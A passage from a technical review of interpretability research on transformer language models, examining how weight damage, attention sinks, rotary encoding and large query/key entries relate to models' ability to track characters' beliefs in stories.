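where k(r) is entry r of the key and x(c) is entry c of the hidden state that enters the matrix. The slope is steep where the key has a large entry. Since the sensitivity score squares the gradient, a key entry ten times as large makes the score a hundred times as high, other things being equal. Softmax ignores anything that raises all scores equally, so what counts in the end is how much the keys of different tokens differ in that entry. A pair that separates the sink from all other tokens, like the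 one Jonasson found in Phi-1, would therefore attract high sensitivity scores on almost any text.

Wu and colleagues removed the weights that scored highest on web text, but they don't show where those weights were. If the web-text weights also cluster around pair 39, the alignment has nothing to do with beliefs.

The same formula explains why the chosen weights cluster in a few rows and columns. For a single token, each entry in the gradient is the product of a factor for its row and a factor for its column, so the largest entries are where both factors are large. This clustering gives the masks a low rank, which is the number of rows in a matrix that are independent of one another. Averaged over the layers of Llama 3 8B, the masks have a rank of 21.69 in the query matrices and 10.5 in the key matrices, while the full matrices have ranks of about 4,021 and 1,023. However, low rank would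 be expected from gradients in general. Jamba's masks have even lower ranks, 11 and 7.75, although Jamba has no rotary encoding and its masks did no harm.

Wu and colleagues also found that the overwritten weights are larger in the query and key matrices than elsewhere, so overwriting changes each of them more. They take this as a sign that the damage works through attention. However, in Llama 3 8B only about 10% of the overwritten weights are in the query and key matrices, while about 81% are in the feed-forward matrices. Damage to the feed-forward part could also shift a sink, because the massive activations that usually accompany sinks arise largely there. Wu and colleagues do not report overwriting the query and key weights separately from the others, which would have shown which weights matter.

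### How much a slow pair reveals about word order

Wu and colleagues interpret damage at the dominant frequency as damage to position encoding, and they use this to explain why the models copied text less well. Their explanation depends on the dominant pairs carrying information about order, but the pairs around number 39 turn very slowly. Wu and colleagues give the constant b in the rotation formula as 50,000, but Meta set it to 500,000 in Llama 3. With that value, pair 39 turns by 0.019 degrees per token, or about 3 degrees over a story of 150 tokens. Even with 50,000, it would turn by only about 12 degrees over the same story.

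Suppose that pair 39 contributes as much as 5 to an attention score, which would be a lot, and that a story mentions the drawer and the key cabinet 25 tokens apart. The pair turns by half a degree between the two mentions. This changes its contribution by at most 0.04, which would change the ratio of attention between the two words by about 4%. A difference in meaning between the two words' keys could easily have a larger effect.

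Jonasson's analysis of Phi-1 points to the same conclusion. He took the average query and key of one head and calculated how their score changes with distance, with and without pair 12, the slow pair with the largest entries. At distances of up to about 50 tokens, over which this pair turns by about 3 degrees, leaving it out shifted all the scores by nearly the same amount, and a uniform shift does not change the softmax output. At longer distances, however, the pair lowered the scores, which would otherwise have risen again whenever the faster pairs came back into phase.

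By Jonasson's reasoning, only pairs that never complete a full rotation within the context length can do this. Llama 3 8B accepts 8,192 tokens, so in that model these are pairs 35 to 63. Pair 39 is well within this range and probably plays a similar role to pair 12 in Phi-1.

Heads that depend on exact distance seem to use other pairs. In *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues studied heads that always attend to the token a fixed number of places back, and found that in the open models they analysed, these heads rely on medium and high frequencies. If the damage disrupted position tracking, such heads should start attending to the wrong tokens. Checking for this would be a more direct test than the copying task.

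Pair 39 still matters because its entries are large, so changing the weights that feed it can move attention scores a long way. For example, a change of 0.1 in an entry of the query shifts the undivided score by 1.5 if the matching entry of the key is 15, but by only 0.05 if it is 0.5. Over the length of a short story, though, a slow pair barely rotates, so damage to it would mainly change which tokens a head attends to most and would hardly affect how its attention depends on distance.

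### The angles between queries and keys

To test whether the first token's key turns away, Wu and colleagues published average lengths and angles before rotary encoding, after it, and after the damage. The first five rows of the table are their figures. The other rows are calculated from these, assuming each head's vectors have 128 entries, as in Llama 3 8B. Each score is the query's length times the key's length times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, divided by √128, or about 11.3.

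| | Before rotation | After rotation | After damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of query | 12.95 | 12.95 | 12.76 |
| Length of first key | 4.22 | 4.22 | 3.91 |
| Length of other keys | 22.48 | 22.48 | 22.19 |
| Angle from query to first key | 66.35° | 66.46° | 69.22° |
| Angle from query to other keys | 93.34° | 96.81° | 95.20° |
| Score of first key | 1.94 | 1.93 | 1.56 |
| Score of other keys | −1.50 | −3.05 | −2.27 |
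| Gap between the scores | 3.44 | 4.98 | 3.83 |
| Attention to first token relative to another token | 31 times | 146 times | 46 times |

The damage narrows the gap from 4.98 to 3.83. Softmax turns gaps into ratios by taking the exponential, so the first token's attention falls from about 146 times that of an average other token to about 46 times. For the last token of a 150-token story, the first token's share of attention would fall from 49% to 24%. Changes of two or three degrees can therefore have a large effect on attention, and to that extent the figures support Wu and colleagues.

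Wu and colleagues write that rotary encoding reduces the angle between the query and the first key, and that the damage undoes this. Their measurements don't support this account. In their table, rotary encoding slightly widens that angle, by 0.11 degrees, and widens the angle between the query and the other keys by 3.47 degrees. The change in the other keys accounts for the whole rise in the gap from 3.44 to 4.98.

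The other keys also account for most of the narrowing gap between the first key's score and their average. The first key's score falls by 0.36, while the average of the others rises by 0.78, about two-thirds of the narrowing. The other keys are more than five times as long as the first, so a small change in angle has a larger effect on their scores. Wu and colleagues treat them as stable because their angle to the query changes by only 1.6 degrees and stays close to 90. The drop in the first key's score is partly due to shorter vectors, and its change of angle explains less than a fifth of the narrowing. At 69 degrees, the damaged query and first key are much closer to their original angle than to a right angle, although Wu called them "nearly orthogonal" in his seminar talk.

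The table better fits a version of the claim in which rotary encoding strengthens the sink by lowering the scores of ordinary tokens, and the damage removes about half of that effect. Jonasson's work suggests one way this lowering could happen. In the slow pairs with the largest entries, the average query and the average key start at an angle from which any rotation within the model's text limit reduces their dot product. The published averages don't show whether those pairs cause the lowering here.

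The calculated scores are products of averages, so they are only a rough guide. Softmax gives disproportionate weight to high scores, which averaging hides. If half of the other tokens scored 2 points above their average and half scored 2 points below it, together they would draw almost four times as much attention as the calculation assumes, and the first token's share before the damage would be about 21%, not 49%. Wu and colleagues also took the queries only from places where the sink had shifted, so some change in the scores was bound to appear, and the table can't show how large the change was in a typical place.

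### How far the sinks shift

Wu and colleagues counted a sink as shifted if its attention changed by more than 0.01. More than 30% of the sinks in layer 10 shifted, which they describe as severe disruption. But the threshold is low, so a sink that falls from 90% of a token's attention to 88.5% counts the same as one that falls to 20%. They also report how random masks affect story scores and perplexity, but not how they affect sinks, so it is unclear how many sinks would cross the threshold after harmless changes.

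Wu and colleagues illustrate a shift with the opening lines of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* and one head in the first layer of Llama 3 8B. Before the damage, the head attends to "the", "of" and "lest", which they describe as function words. Afterwards it attends to commas. (The "lest" is presumably the end of "cruellest" in the poem's first line, not the conjunction.) The illustration leaves out the division by √d before the softmax, which exaggerates differences in attention. If two tokens' scores differ by 1 after the division, they get attention in a ratio of 2.7 to 1 in the running model, but about 82,000 to 1 in the illustration. A slight change in the order of the scores can therefore look like a complete switch from one word to another.

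### The comparison with Jamba

If the damage depends on rotary encoding, a model without it should be unharmed. Wu and colleagues tested one such model, AI21's Jamba 1.5 Mini. After they overwrote the chosen weights, its average on the stories rose from 61.81 to 63.44 and its perplexity fell from 7.77 to 7.67. Jamba's queries and keys also have no dominant frequency, and the sensitive weights have no clear relation to the large entries. Wu and colleagues conclude that Jamba has no position-dependent structure for the changes to disrupt.

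But Jamba differs from the other fourteen models in more than its position encoding. Only one in eight of its layers uses attention. The rest are state-space layers, which carry information forward in a running summary that they update at every token. Wu and colleagues overwrote weights only in the attention and feed-forward matrices, so they did not change most of the weights that Jamba uses to move information between tokens. Jamba also divides many of its feed-forward parts into experts and sends each token through only a few of them, which limits how many tokens a damaged weight can affect. Any of these differences could explain why the masks did no harm.

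A fairer comparison would keep attention in every layer and change only the position encoding. Older open models such as Meta's OPT, which adds a learned vector for each position to the token's hidden state, would come closer. The cleanest test would be to train two small models on the same text, one with rotary encoding and one without, and run the same search on both. However, small models may be too weak at belief stories to show a loss.

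### Whether sinks need rotary encoding

The explanation also ties the attention sink to rotary encoding. Gu and colleagues tested this link more directly by training small models with several kinds of position encoding. They found that the choice of encoding did not affect whether sinks emerged, and that sinks appeared even in models with no explicit position encoding.

Ruscio (2025) argued in a conference talk that rotary encoding does help, because it leaves the first token unrotated and so gives the model an easy target. But the lack of rotation can't directly affect attention scores, which depend on position only through the gap between two tokens. Numbering the tokens from 1,000 instead of 0 would rotate the first token but leave every score unchanged.

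In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) fed five rotary models 100 64-token Wikipedia passages without the special opening marker, and rotated the first token's key as if the token were at a random later position. In a separate experiment, they forced the token at position 16 to attend only to itself, as the first token always must. The table gives the percentage of heads in which a token received more than 30% of the attention on average.

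| Model | First token, unchanged | First token, key rotated to another position | Token 16, unchanged | Token 16, attending only to itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 93.1 | 92.7 | 0.7 | 84.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 92.2 | 91.3 | 0.1 | 74.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.4 | 15.3 | 3.7 | 15.1 |
| Qwen2-7B | 81.7 | 79.3 | 0.0 | 50.9 |
| Pythia 1B | 73.4 | 75.5 | 0.0 | 47.0 |

Changing the rotation made almost no difference except in Mistral, where it strengthened a sink that was weak without the opening marker. Forcing a token to attend to itself created a new sink in every model, though only a weak one in Mistral. Doing this in the first three layers alone produced at least 90% of the effect.

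Kiya and colleagues think the key factor is the output of attention. For most tokens, it mixes many values, but the first token gets back only its own value. To test this without manipulating attention directly, they used passages made of one repeated word, so that every token had the same value and mixing changed nothing. In Llama 3.2 3B, massive activations appeared at every position. When they inserted a different word, the massive activations remained at the positions before it and subsided after it. Two of the other models behaved similarly, but the effect was weaker and less regular in Mistral and Pythia. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) also traces sinks to the way attention combines values, with neurons in the feed-forward part amplifying the difference.

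The rotation experiment doesn't fully test Wu and colleagues' argument. In a pair as slow as number 39 in Llama 3 8B, moving a key by 63 positions turns it by only 1.2 degrees. If a sink depends on the direction of its key in a slow pair, as in Jonasson's Phi-1 head, the intervention would barely disturb it. Kiya and colleagues also didn't change the rotation of the queries or the other keys, which is where rotary encoding has its effect in Wu and colleagues' table. The experiment's results rule out the idea that the first token becomes a sink because of its own place in the rotation, but not that rotary encoding makes the sink stronger.

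The clearest account of an attention sink in a model without rotary encoding is a study of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) examines the 124-million-parameter version, which adds a learned position vector to each token's hidden state before the first layer. On 300 short passages of prose, mathematics and code, tokens in the second half of a passage gave the first token 56.3% of their attention, averaged over the heads of layers 4 to 11.

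GPT-2 adds a fixed vector, the query bias, to every query in a head. All queries therefore share a component, and any key that lines up with it gains attention from every token. The feed-forward part of the first layer turns the vector for position 1 into a signal with three very large entries. The key matrices of later layers convert those entries into a key that lines up with the query bias. Ran-Milo and colleagues then changed each component separately and measured the first token's share of attention again:

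- Giving the first token the position vector of the second cut the share to 1.7%.
- Exchanging the processed position signals of the first two tokens cut it to 3.5%, while exchanging the raw position vectors at the same point left it at 55.7%.
- Setting the query bias to zero cut it to 25.1%.
- Zeroing the three columns of the key matrices that read the large entries cut it to 36.7%, while zeroing three random columns had no effect.
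- Erasing the identity of the first token left it at 56.1%.

Wu and colleagues' chain lacks tests like these, which each change a single step and show the effect on the sink. The control with random columns also concentrates its changes as much as the real test does, which a control with scattered random weights would not.

In GPT-2, position encoding causes the sink. But Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that other models have sinks without a query bias, without feed-forward layers or without any position encoding, so sinks must form in different ways in different models. A rotary model adds no position vector to the hidden state, but it can still identify the first token because that token attends only to itself. This fits what Kiya and colleagues found.

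Sinks therefore don't need rotary encoding. Rotary encoding probably influences which entries of the queries and keys a model uses to maintain the sink, with the slow pairs being the most suitable. This would explain why Jonasson found the sink in a slow pair even though changing the first key's position has so little effect. It would also explain why damage to a slow pair could weaken a sink without disrupting the model's ability to track token order.

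### From the sink to the stories

The last step in the chain, that a shifted attention sink makes the model worse at reading, is plausible. If the first token's share of attention falls from 49% to 24%, the combined share of all other tokens rises from 51% to 76%, and the head adds material to the hidden state that it used to keep out.

Gu and colleagues provide some evidence that trained models rely on their attention sinks. They gave small models an extra learned key, which became the sink in place of the first token. Removing such additions after training eliminated the sink and substantially worsened performance. Models seem to acquire this reliance during training, since they can also learn to work without a sink. Their one-billion-parameter model without sinks reached a loss of 3.10, compared with 3.07 for one with ordinary attention.

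However, a weakened sink should make a model worse at reading any text, because most attention heads have a sink whatever the text is about. This fits the models whose perplexity rose as their scores on the stories fell. It fits Llama 3.2 3B less well, because that model's perplexity hardly changed. If the proposed causal chain is right, the models whose sinks shifted most should also have had the largest drops on the stories, but Wu and colleagues don't report this comparison.

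Jamba is also a problem for the claim that the models fail at the stories because they can no longer locate information in a text. Even undamaged, Jamba copies passages much less well as they get longer, yet it does as well on the belief stories as the undamaged Llama 3 8B. So a model can do well on these stories despite copying poorly, at least if it relies mainly on state-space layers.

Two experiments could test the sink's role by changing attention scores instead of weights. The first would subtract about 1.15, the narrowing shown in the table, from the first token's attention score in every head of an undamaged model. If the weaker sink causes the damage, the model should lose about as many points on the stories as it did with the overwritten weights. The second would raise the first token's attention scores in the damaged model until that token regained its old share of attention. If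 the model still did poorly on the stories, the overwritten weights must be causing the harm in some other way.

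## Large query and key values in models with rotary encoding

Damaged weights affect attention only through the queries, keys and values they produce, so researchers can also change those vectors directly. In *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding*, Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025) did this in three models with rotary encoding. They replaced a single entry in each query and key while the model read its prompt. The models then failed almost completely at school mathematics and at copying a number out of a text, but still answered most simple factual questions correctly. The researchers conclude that the models use the largest entries more to understand the prompt than to recall facts. The results leave little doubt that the models depend on these entries, but it is less clear what the entries do.

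### What counts as a massive value

Jin and colleagues measure the size of each entry over a whole text. For entry d in the queries of head h, they square its value at every token s, add up the squares and take the square root:

M(h, d) = √( Σ Q(s, h, d)² )

The entry is a massive value if M(h, d) is more than five times the average for all entries in that head. The same rule applies to keys. The factor of five is a practical choice without a theoretical basis.

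Suppose that 127 of a head's 128 entries have a size of 1. The last one then needs a size of about 5.2 to count as massive, which gives it 17% of the vector's squared length. Its share of the effect on attention can be larger. If the query and the key both have such an entry in the same place, the product of the two is about 27. The other 127 products are each 1 or −1, and if their signs are random, their sum is typically about 11 or −11, so the one large product can outweigh all the others combined.

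Massive values are large entries in the query and key vectors. Despite the name, they form no regular pattern in the value vectors. They occur in similar places in different heads and appear from the first layer on. Jin and colleagues found them in every model with rotary encoding they examined, including Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral, and in none of those without it, such as GPT-2, OPT and Jamba. They found the pattern both before and after the rotation, so the trained weights must produce the large entries, although rotary encoding presumably influenced those weights during training.

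### Replacing one entry per head

For each token, every layer of Llama 3 8B computes 32 query vectors but only 8 key vectors, because groups of four heads share their keys. Jin and colleagues replaced the largest entry in each of these 40 vectors with the average of all entries, which is close to zero. They did this for every token of the prompt, which changed 0.8% of the query and key entries. Doing the same through the weights would require overwriting whole rows of the query and key matrices. If the largest entries always came from the same rows, that would be about 5.2 million weights, at least 25 times as many as Wu and colleagues overwrote in this model.

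Jin and colleagues stopped replacing entries once the model began to write its answer, because they wanted to damage only how it processes the prompt. This works only partly, because the model stores the prompt's keys and uses them again for every token of the answer. The damaged keys therefore keep affecting what it writes.

The table shows the percentage scores of the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B. In the passkey task, the model has to find a number in a long run of meaningless sentences. IMDB is a collection of film reviews that the model has to label positive or negative. The last five rows give scores on questions with two possible answers.

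| Task | Expected from guessing | Unchanged | Smallest entries replaced | Largest entries replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | about 0 | 76.9 | 77.4 | 4.0 |
| AQUA-RAT (algebra, five options) | 20 | 53.5 | 53.9 | 9.7 |
| Passkey, prompt of up to 128 tokens | 0 | 100 | 100 | 9 |
| Passkey, up to 256 or 1,024 tokens | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| IMDB | 50 | 95.4 | 95.4 | 11.0 |
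| Locations of cities | 50 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 88.2 |
| Sports facts | 50 | 95.0 | 94.5 | 74.5 |
| Art facts | 50 | 93.5 | 93.0 | 64.0 |
| Technology facts | 50 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 74.9 |
| Facts about celebrities | 50 | 95.0 | 95.5 | 73.0 |

Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B gave similar results. The value used to replace the largest entries also makes little difference. When Jin and colleagues set them to zero, Llama's GSM8K score still fell to 1.6%.

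The control is weak, however, because replacing an entry of 0.02 with an average of 0.01 barely changes the vector. Replacing the smallest entries would therefore have little effect even if every entry of ordinary size mattered. Jin and colleagues replaced up to 20 of the smallest entries in each vector with little effect, but the combined change can still be much smaller than one large change. A fairer control would change ordinary entries by enough to move the whole vector as far as the main experiment does.

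### Misreading or failing to answer

Random guessing would label about half the film reviews correctly, but Llama scored only 11%. To score that low by misreading, it would have to recognize the sentiment in most reviews and then report the opposite. Much more likely, it usually gave no usable answer. If it guessed whenever it did answer, it failed to answer about 78% of the time. The algebra score of 9.7% is also below chance.

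The outputs Jin and colleagues published support this reading. When asked to label a review, the damaged Llama wrote more film reviews or repeated its instructions. Qwen proposed a story in which a character named Lena discusses Ingmar Bergman at a film festival in Stockholm. One of the reviews in the test is about a Swedish film whose main character is called Lena, and it mentions Stockholm and Bergman. The damaged model had evidently processed details of the review but failed to use them for the task it was given.

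That is still a failure to use the prompt, since the instruction is part of it. But a score of 11% measures how often the model both followed the instruction and got the label right, so it can't show how much of the review the model understood. Comparing the probabilities the model gives to "positive" and "negative" would measure this more directly, because the comparison works even if the model would have written something else.

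### Knowledge in the prompt and knowledge in the weights

Jin and colleagues distinguish contextual knowledge, which the model has to take from the prompt, from parametric knowledge, which it learned in training and stores in its weights. The passkey is contextual because the number appears only in the prompt, while the location of Tokyo is parametric. They argue that massive values matter greatly for contextual knowledge and only slightly for parametric knowledge.

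Part of the contrast comes from the scoring, because guessing on every question scores 50% on the facts and nothing on the passkeys. A fairer comparison is how much of each above-chance score survives. Llama keeps 77% of its above-chance score on cities, but only about half on sports and celebrities and less than a third on art. These losses are large, but the city questions show that the damaged model can still recall many facts, which it couldn't do if its output had broken down altogether.

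The tasks also differ in length and difficulty. A question about a city is one short sentence, while a review can run to hundreds of words and a mathematics problem takes several steps. The factual questions also require some reading, because the model has to identify which city the question names. A fairer comparison would use short yes-or-no questions about invented cities, with the answers given in the prompt.

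One test by Jin and colleagues avoids most of these problems. They put a false claim before a factual question. For example, they said that New York had become a city in the United Kingdom, then asked whether it was still in the United States. The undamaged Llama and Qwen models scored about 50%, and the damaged ones scored clearly higher. General damage to a model's output wouldn't normally make its answers more accurate, so this is the best evidence that the damage weakens the influence of the prompt relative to what the model already knows. The 50% score could mean that the undamaged models were guessing, as Jin and colleagues say, or that they accepted the false claim on some questions and rejected it on others.

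Their evidence from quantization is less direct. They compressed Llama 3 8B with three methods. Two of them, AWQ and SmoothQuant, protect large values, and the compressed models did well on all the tasks. With the third, GPTQ, which has no such protection, the model kept only about three-quarters of its original scores in mathematics, while its factual scores held up. However, the methods differ in other ways too, and rounding errors may harm multi-step mathematics more than yes-or-no questions. AWQ and SmoothQuant also identify large entries in the vectors that go into a matrix, whereas massive values are in the queries and keys that come out. A better test would use one method twice, with and without protecting the rows that produce massive values.

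### Why large entries gather in slow pairs

Massive values occur mostly in the rotary pairs that turn slowly. In *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024), Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues measured the average length of each pair in Gemma 7B, an open-weight model from Google, and found that the slow pairs were the longest in every layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the long pairs start at around pair 40 of 64. This is also where Wu and colleagues found the largest entries, and many of their sensitive weights, in a layer of Llama 3 8B.

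A large entry in a fast pair is hard to use for anything except position. Suppose that a query and a key point the same way in one pair and that the product of their lengths there is 25. In pair 0, which turns by one radian per token, the pair adds 25 to the unscaled attention score if the two tokens are at the same position, −10 if they are two positions apart, 24 at a gap of six and −21 at a gap of ten. The same word would therefore raise or lower the score depending on its exact position. In pair 40 of Llama 3 8B, which turns much more slowly, the contribution is still 24 at a gap of 1,000 tokens. Training should therefore tend to keep the fast pairs small unless a head needs to attend at a fixed distance. Barbero and colleagues found heads in Gemma that always attend to the current or the previous token, and these heads rely on the fastest pairs, which is consistent with the results of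 Cheng and colleagues.

If slow pairs are useful because they barely turn, stopping them altogether shouldn't hurt the model. Barbero and colleagues tested this by training two-billion-parameter models on Wikipedia. Perplexity was 4.46 with standard rotary encoding, 4.44 without rotation in the slowest quarter of the pairs, and 4.86 without any rotation. On a second dataset, of instructions and answers, removing rotation from the slowest quarter made practically no difference. The researchers suspect that slow pairs carry meaning, since two tokens can match in these pairs regardless of the distance between them.

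Jonasson explains the large entries differently, as a way to hold attention scores down, which only pairs that never complete a circle can do over the whole text. The condition is

θ < 2π / L

where θ is the angle the pair turns per token and L is the longest text the model accepts. Llama 2 7B accepts 4,096 tokens, so pairs 46 to 63 qualify, or 28% of the total. Jonasson took the average key of every head and looked for pairs in it with a length above 6. The qualifying 28% contained 95% of them, and practically all of those with a length above 9.

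In 79% of the pairs longer than 9, the average query and key also start at an angle that keeps the pair's contribution below its initial value throughout the text. The idea that slow pairs carry meaning doesn't predict any particular angle, so this finding favours Jonasson's explanation, at least for many of the largest entries.

### Meaning or a common offset

The two explanations lead to different interpretations of Jin and colleagues' experiment. If the large entries carry the meaning of particular words, removing them erases part of the model's information about its prompt. If they are nearly the same for all ordinary words, they carry little information about any one word, and removing them would mainly disturb how the head divides its attention by default.

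Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B where this second possibility is easy to see. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends to it. Otherwise it attends to the beginning-of-sequence marker. In one slow pair, almost every ordinary token has the same query, about (−4.1, 11.3), and the same key, about (11.2, −3.5). The marker's key is about (−2.5, 1.3). Ignoring the very slow rotation, the pair contributes

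- ordinary token: (−4.1 × 11.2) + (11.3 × −3.5) ≈ −85.5
- marker: (−4.1 × −2.5) + (11.3 × 1.3) ≈ 24.9

Queries in this model have 256 entries, so the head divides these numbers by 16 before the softmax. The gap between them is then 6.9, which multiplies the marker's attention relative to an ordinary token's by about 1,000. Setting the largest entry of the query (11.3) and of the ordinary key (11.2) to zero makes the contributions 0 for an ordinary token and about 10 for the marker, which reduces the factor of 1,000 to about 2. The head would lose its attention sink and start mixing in ordinary words.

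In this head, the pair distinguishes the marker from everything else and carries hardly any other information. This doesn't fit Jin and colleagues' view that massive values in slow pairs mainly encode rich semantic content, although other heads may work differently.

The pattern extends well beyond this head. Wertheimer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs*, studied the queries and keys of Llama 3 8B, with further tests on Gemma and Olmo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. In a typical head, the keys and the queries form two tight clusters that point in partly opposite directions, so most scores are negative. The first token's key is short, which keeps its scores near zero and therefore above the negative ones. A relevant token can compete with this sink if the angle between its key and the query is 90 degrees or less, so the key doesn't have to point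 the same way as the query.

In Llama 3 8B, one direction accounts for more than 75% of the squared length of the keys and queries before rotation, averaged over heads. Much of each vector is therefore shared by nearly all tokens. Wertheimer and colleagues also found that rotation pushes the two clusters further apart within the text length used in training, which agrees with the wider angles Wu and colleagues measured after rotation.

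A different replacement value could distinguish between the two explanations. Jin and colleagues replaced each large entry with an average close to zero, which removes both the part shared across tokens and the part specific to each token. Replacing each entry with its own average over all ordinary tokens would remove only the token-specific part. If the model could still find a passkey, the large entries would matter mainly as an offset. If it failed, they would have to carry information about individual tokens.

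Some evidence ties slow pairs to copying from the prompt. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) studied heads that attend to a needed piece of text far back in the prompt. The task was to find a random code hidden in passages from old books. Zeroing the 32 slowest of the 128 entries in these heads cut the success rate from 100% to 18%, while zeroing 32 random entries left it at 98%. Zeroing the 32 slowest entries in other heads in the same layers had no effect.

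Random entries are a better control than the smallest ones, and the comparison with other heads shows that the damage depends on which heads are changed. Neither comparison shows what the slow entries do. A retrieval head may need them to recognize the code or to keep its attention off the thousands of other tokens.

Rotation itself can also matter in a model that has learned to use it. *Two Principles for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (2026) reports that switching off the rotation of two neighbouring pairs, while leaving their entries in place, could damage a trained model with 380 million parameters. For the most damaging choice of pairs, the average score on six tasks that require finding information in a text fell from 27.7% to 21.6%, while scores on commonsense questions barely changed. Barbero and colleagues, by contrast, trained their models without the slowest rotations, so those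 models never came to rely on them. Damaging a trained model can show what that model relies on, but not whether it would have needed the same thing if it had been trained differently.

### Removing rotary encoding and retraining

A method called DroPE makes it possible to study this in an existing model. To help models handle longer texts, Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) remove the rotation from every layer of a trained model and then train it further on texts of the original length (*Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*). For Llama 2 7B, the further training used 20 billion tokens.

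A model without rotary encoding can still work out word order, because no token can attend to later ones, but it learns to do so slowly. Gelberg and colleagues trained a model with about half a billion parameters on 14 billion tokens with rotary encoding, then on another 2 billion without it. This model reached the same perplexity as one that had rotary encoding for all 16 billion tokens, and did better than one that never had it. Rotary encoding seems to help a model learn, even if the trained model can work without it.

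In 2026, a researcher compared the original Llama 2 7B with its DroPE version in a small personal project. The researcher first counted the massive values in both models on ten texts and set them to zero, then ran a version of Jin and colleagues' test, replacing the largest entry in each head with an average. In the table, arrows separate the scores before and after the replacement, in per cent.

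| | With rotary encoding | DroPE version |
|---|---|---|
| Massive values in queries | 1,476 | 901 |
| Massive values in keys | 1,497 | 1,332 |
| Perplexity, unchanged | 1.30 | 1.49 |
| Perplexity, random entries zeroed | 1.31 | 1.49 |
| Perplexity, massive values zeroed | 1,508 | 22.7 |
| Passkey (20 items) | 100 → 0 | 60 → 60 |
| Film reviews (100 items) | 44 → 5 | 30 → 15 |
| Locations of cities (200 items) | 89.5 → 57.5 | 79 → 88.5 |
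| Sports facts (100 items) | 60 → 52 | 73 → 67 |

The original model found every passkey before the damage and none after it, while the DroPE version found as many after the damage as before. The DroPE version's ability to copy a number out of a text apparently no longer depends on the largest entry in each head.

The difference in perplexity looks much smaller when converted back to average loss. Zeroing the massive values raised the loss by about 7.1 in the original model and about 2.7 in the DroPE version. The DroPE version therefore still depends heavily on its massive values, and its smaller increase may come partly from having a quarter fewer of them to zero. The starting perplexities are also strangely low. A perplexity of 1.30 means the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 77%, which suggests the texts were repetitive or the model knew them from training.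 The texts included passages from *Moby-Dick* and *A Tale of Two Cities*, and zeroing the massive values may affect predictions of ordinary prose differently.

The comparison covers one pair of models, and the tests are small. The DroPE version found 12 of 20 passkeys both before and after the damage, but a test this small could miss a moderate loss. Both models scored below chance on the film reviews even before the damage, so their losses there are hard to interpret. The original model also doesn't show the clear contrast between knowledge from the prompt and stored knowledge that Jin and colleagues describe, because its score on cities fell almost to chance.

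Only one of the two models was trained on an additional 20 billion tokens, so they differ in more than rotation. Training the original on the same tokens with its rotation left on would show whether the extra training alone makes a model less dependent on massive values.

Even so, the result shows that a model can learn to rely less on these entries than the original does and still keep at least part of its ability to copy from a prompt. A capability can therefore be fragile because of how a particular model supports it, and further training can change that.

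As of December 2026, no one seems to have published a test of a theory-of-mind mask on a DroPE model. Such a model would be a much closer comparison than Jamba, because Llama 2 7B and its DroPE version have the same layers and matrices. Researchers could run Wu and colleagues' search separately on each version, and on a copy of the original with the same additional training. If the damage works through slow rotary pairs, the sensitive weights in the DroPE version should cluster less around the rows that feed those pairs, and overwriting them should lower its scores less. If overwriting them lowered scores just as much, rotary encoding wouldn't be necessary for the effect. Both versions would first have to score well enough on the belief stories, including the true-belief controls, for a drop to be detectable.

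## How models track beliefs, studied by other methods

Damaging a model shows which parts it needs, but not how it gets from a story to an answer. Several teams have studied this process directly, mostly in undamaged models. They have mostly found general mechanisms for looking up information in the text. If some weights served beliefs in particular, these methods should find parts of the model that handle beliefs and little else.

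### Swapping internal states between stories

Causal mediation uses two stories that differ in one respect. Researchers run the model on both and save its internal states, such as the hidden state of one token after one layer. They then run the model on the first story again, replace one of its internal states with the state saved from the second story, and see whether the model's answer changes.

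This reveals more than an ablation does. A model can lose points for many reasons, but few of them would make it switch to the specific wrong answer that the researchers predicted. The usual score is the share of cases in which the answer changes as predicted.

### How a model looks up what a character knows

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, applied this method mainly to the instruction-tuned Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers. In their stories, two characters each fill an opaque container. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Each question is about what one character believes a container holds, and the correct answer is "unknown" if the character can't know. In an earlier version of the paper, Prakash and colleagues report that the model answered 95.7% of these questions correctly, and 99%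 when the story also stated who could see whom. Each experiment used 80 cases that the model answered correctly.

Suppose the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. According to Prakash and colleagues, the model finds the answer in these steps:

1. In layers 20 to 34, the hidden states of the names and containers record their order of appearance. Bob is the first character and Carla the second, and the bottle is the first object and the cup the second. Prakash and colleagues call these records ordering IDs.
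2. By layers 33 to 38, the token "coffee" has copies of the IDs of Carla and the cup, along with its own ID as the second drink. The token "beer" has the corresponding first IDs.
3. The question mentions Carla and the cup, so their IDs also reach the last token of the prompt, the colon after "Answer".
4. The colon's query now matches the key of "coffee", because both contain the IDs of Carla and the cup. Attention brings back the ID "second drink", but not yet the word.
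5. Between layers 52 and 56, the colon uses that ID to find "coffee" again and copies the word itself.

Steps 4 and 5 are both lookbacks. In a lookback, the model puts one copy of a reference next to information that may be used later, and another at the later token where that information is used. Attention then connects the two copies. This suits a model that processes a story before the question appears.

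The strongest evidence comes from a second story that reverses the order, with Carla filling the cup with tea before Bob fills the bottle with water. The question is the same, so the right answer is "tea". Prakash and colleagues copied the colon's hidden state from this run into the run of the original story. When they copied it after layer 56, the original run produced "tea" in all 80 cases, so by then the state contained the word. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the answer was consistently "beer". That answer is wrong for both stories, but the proposed mechanism predicts it, because the colon's state in the second story refers to the first drink, and the first drink in the original story is beer.

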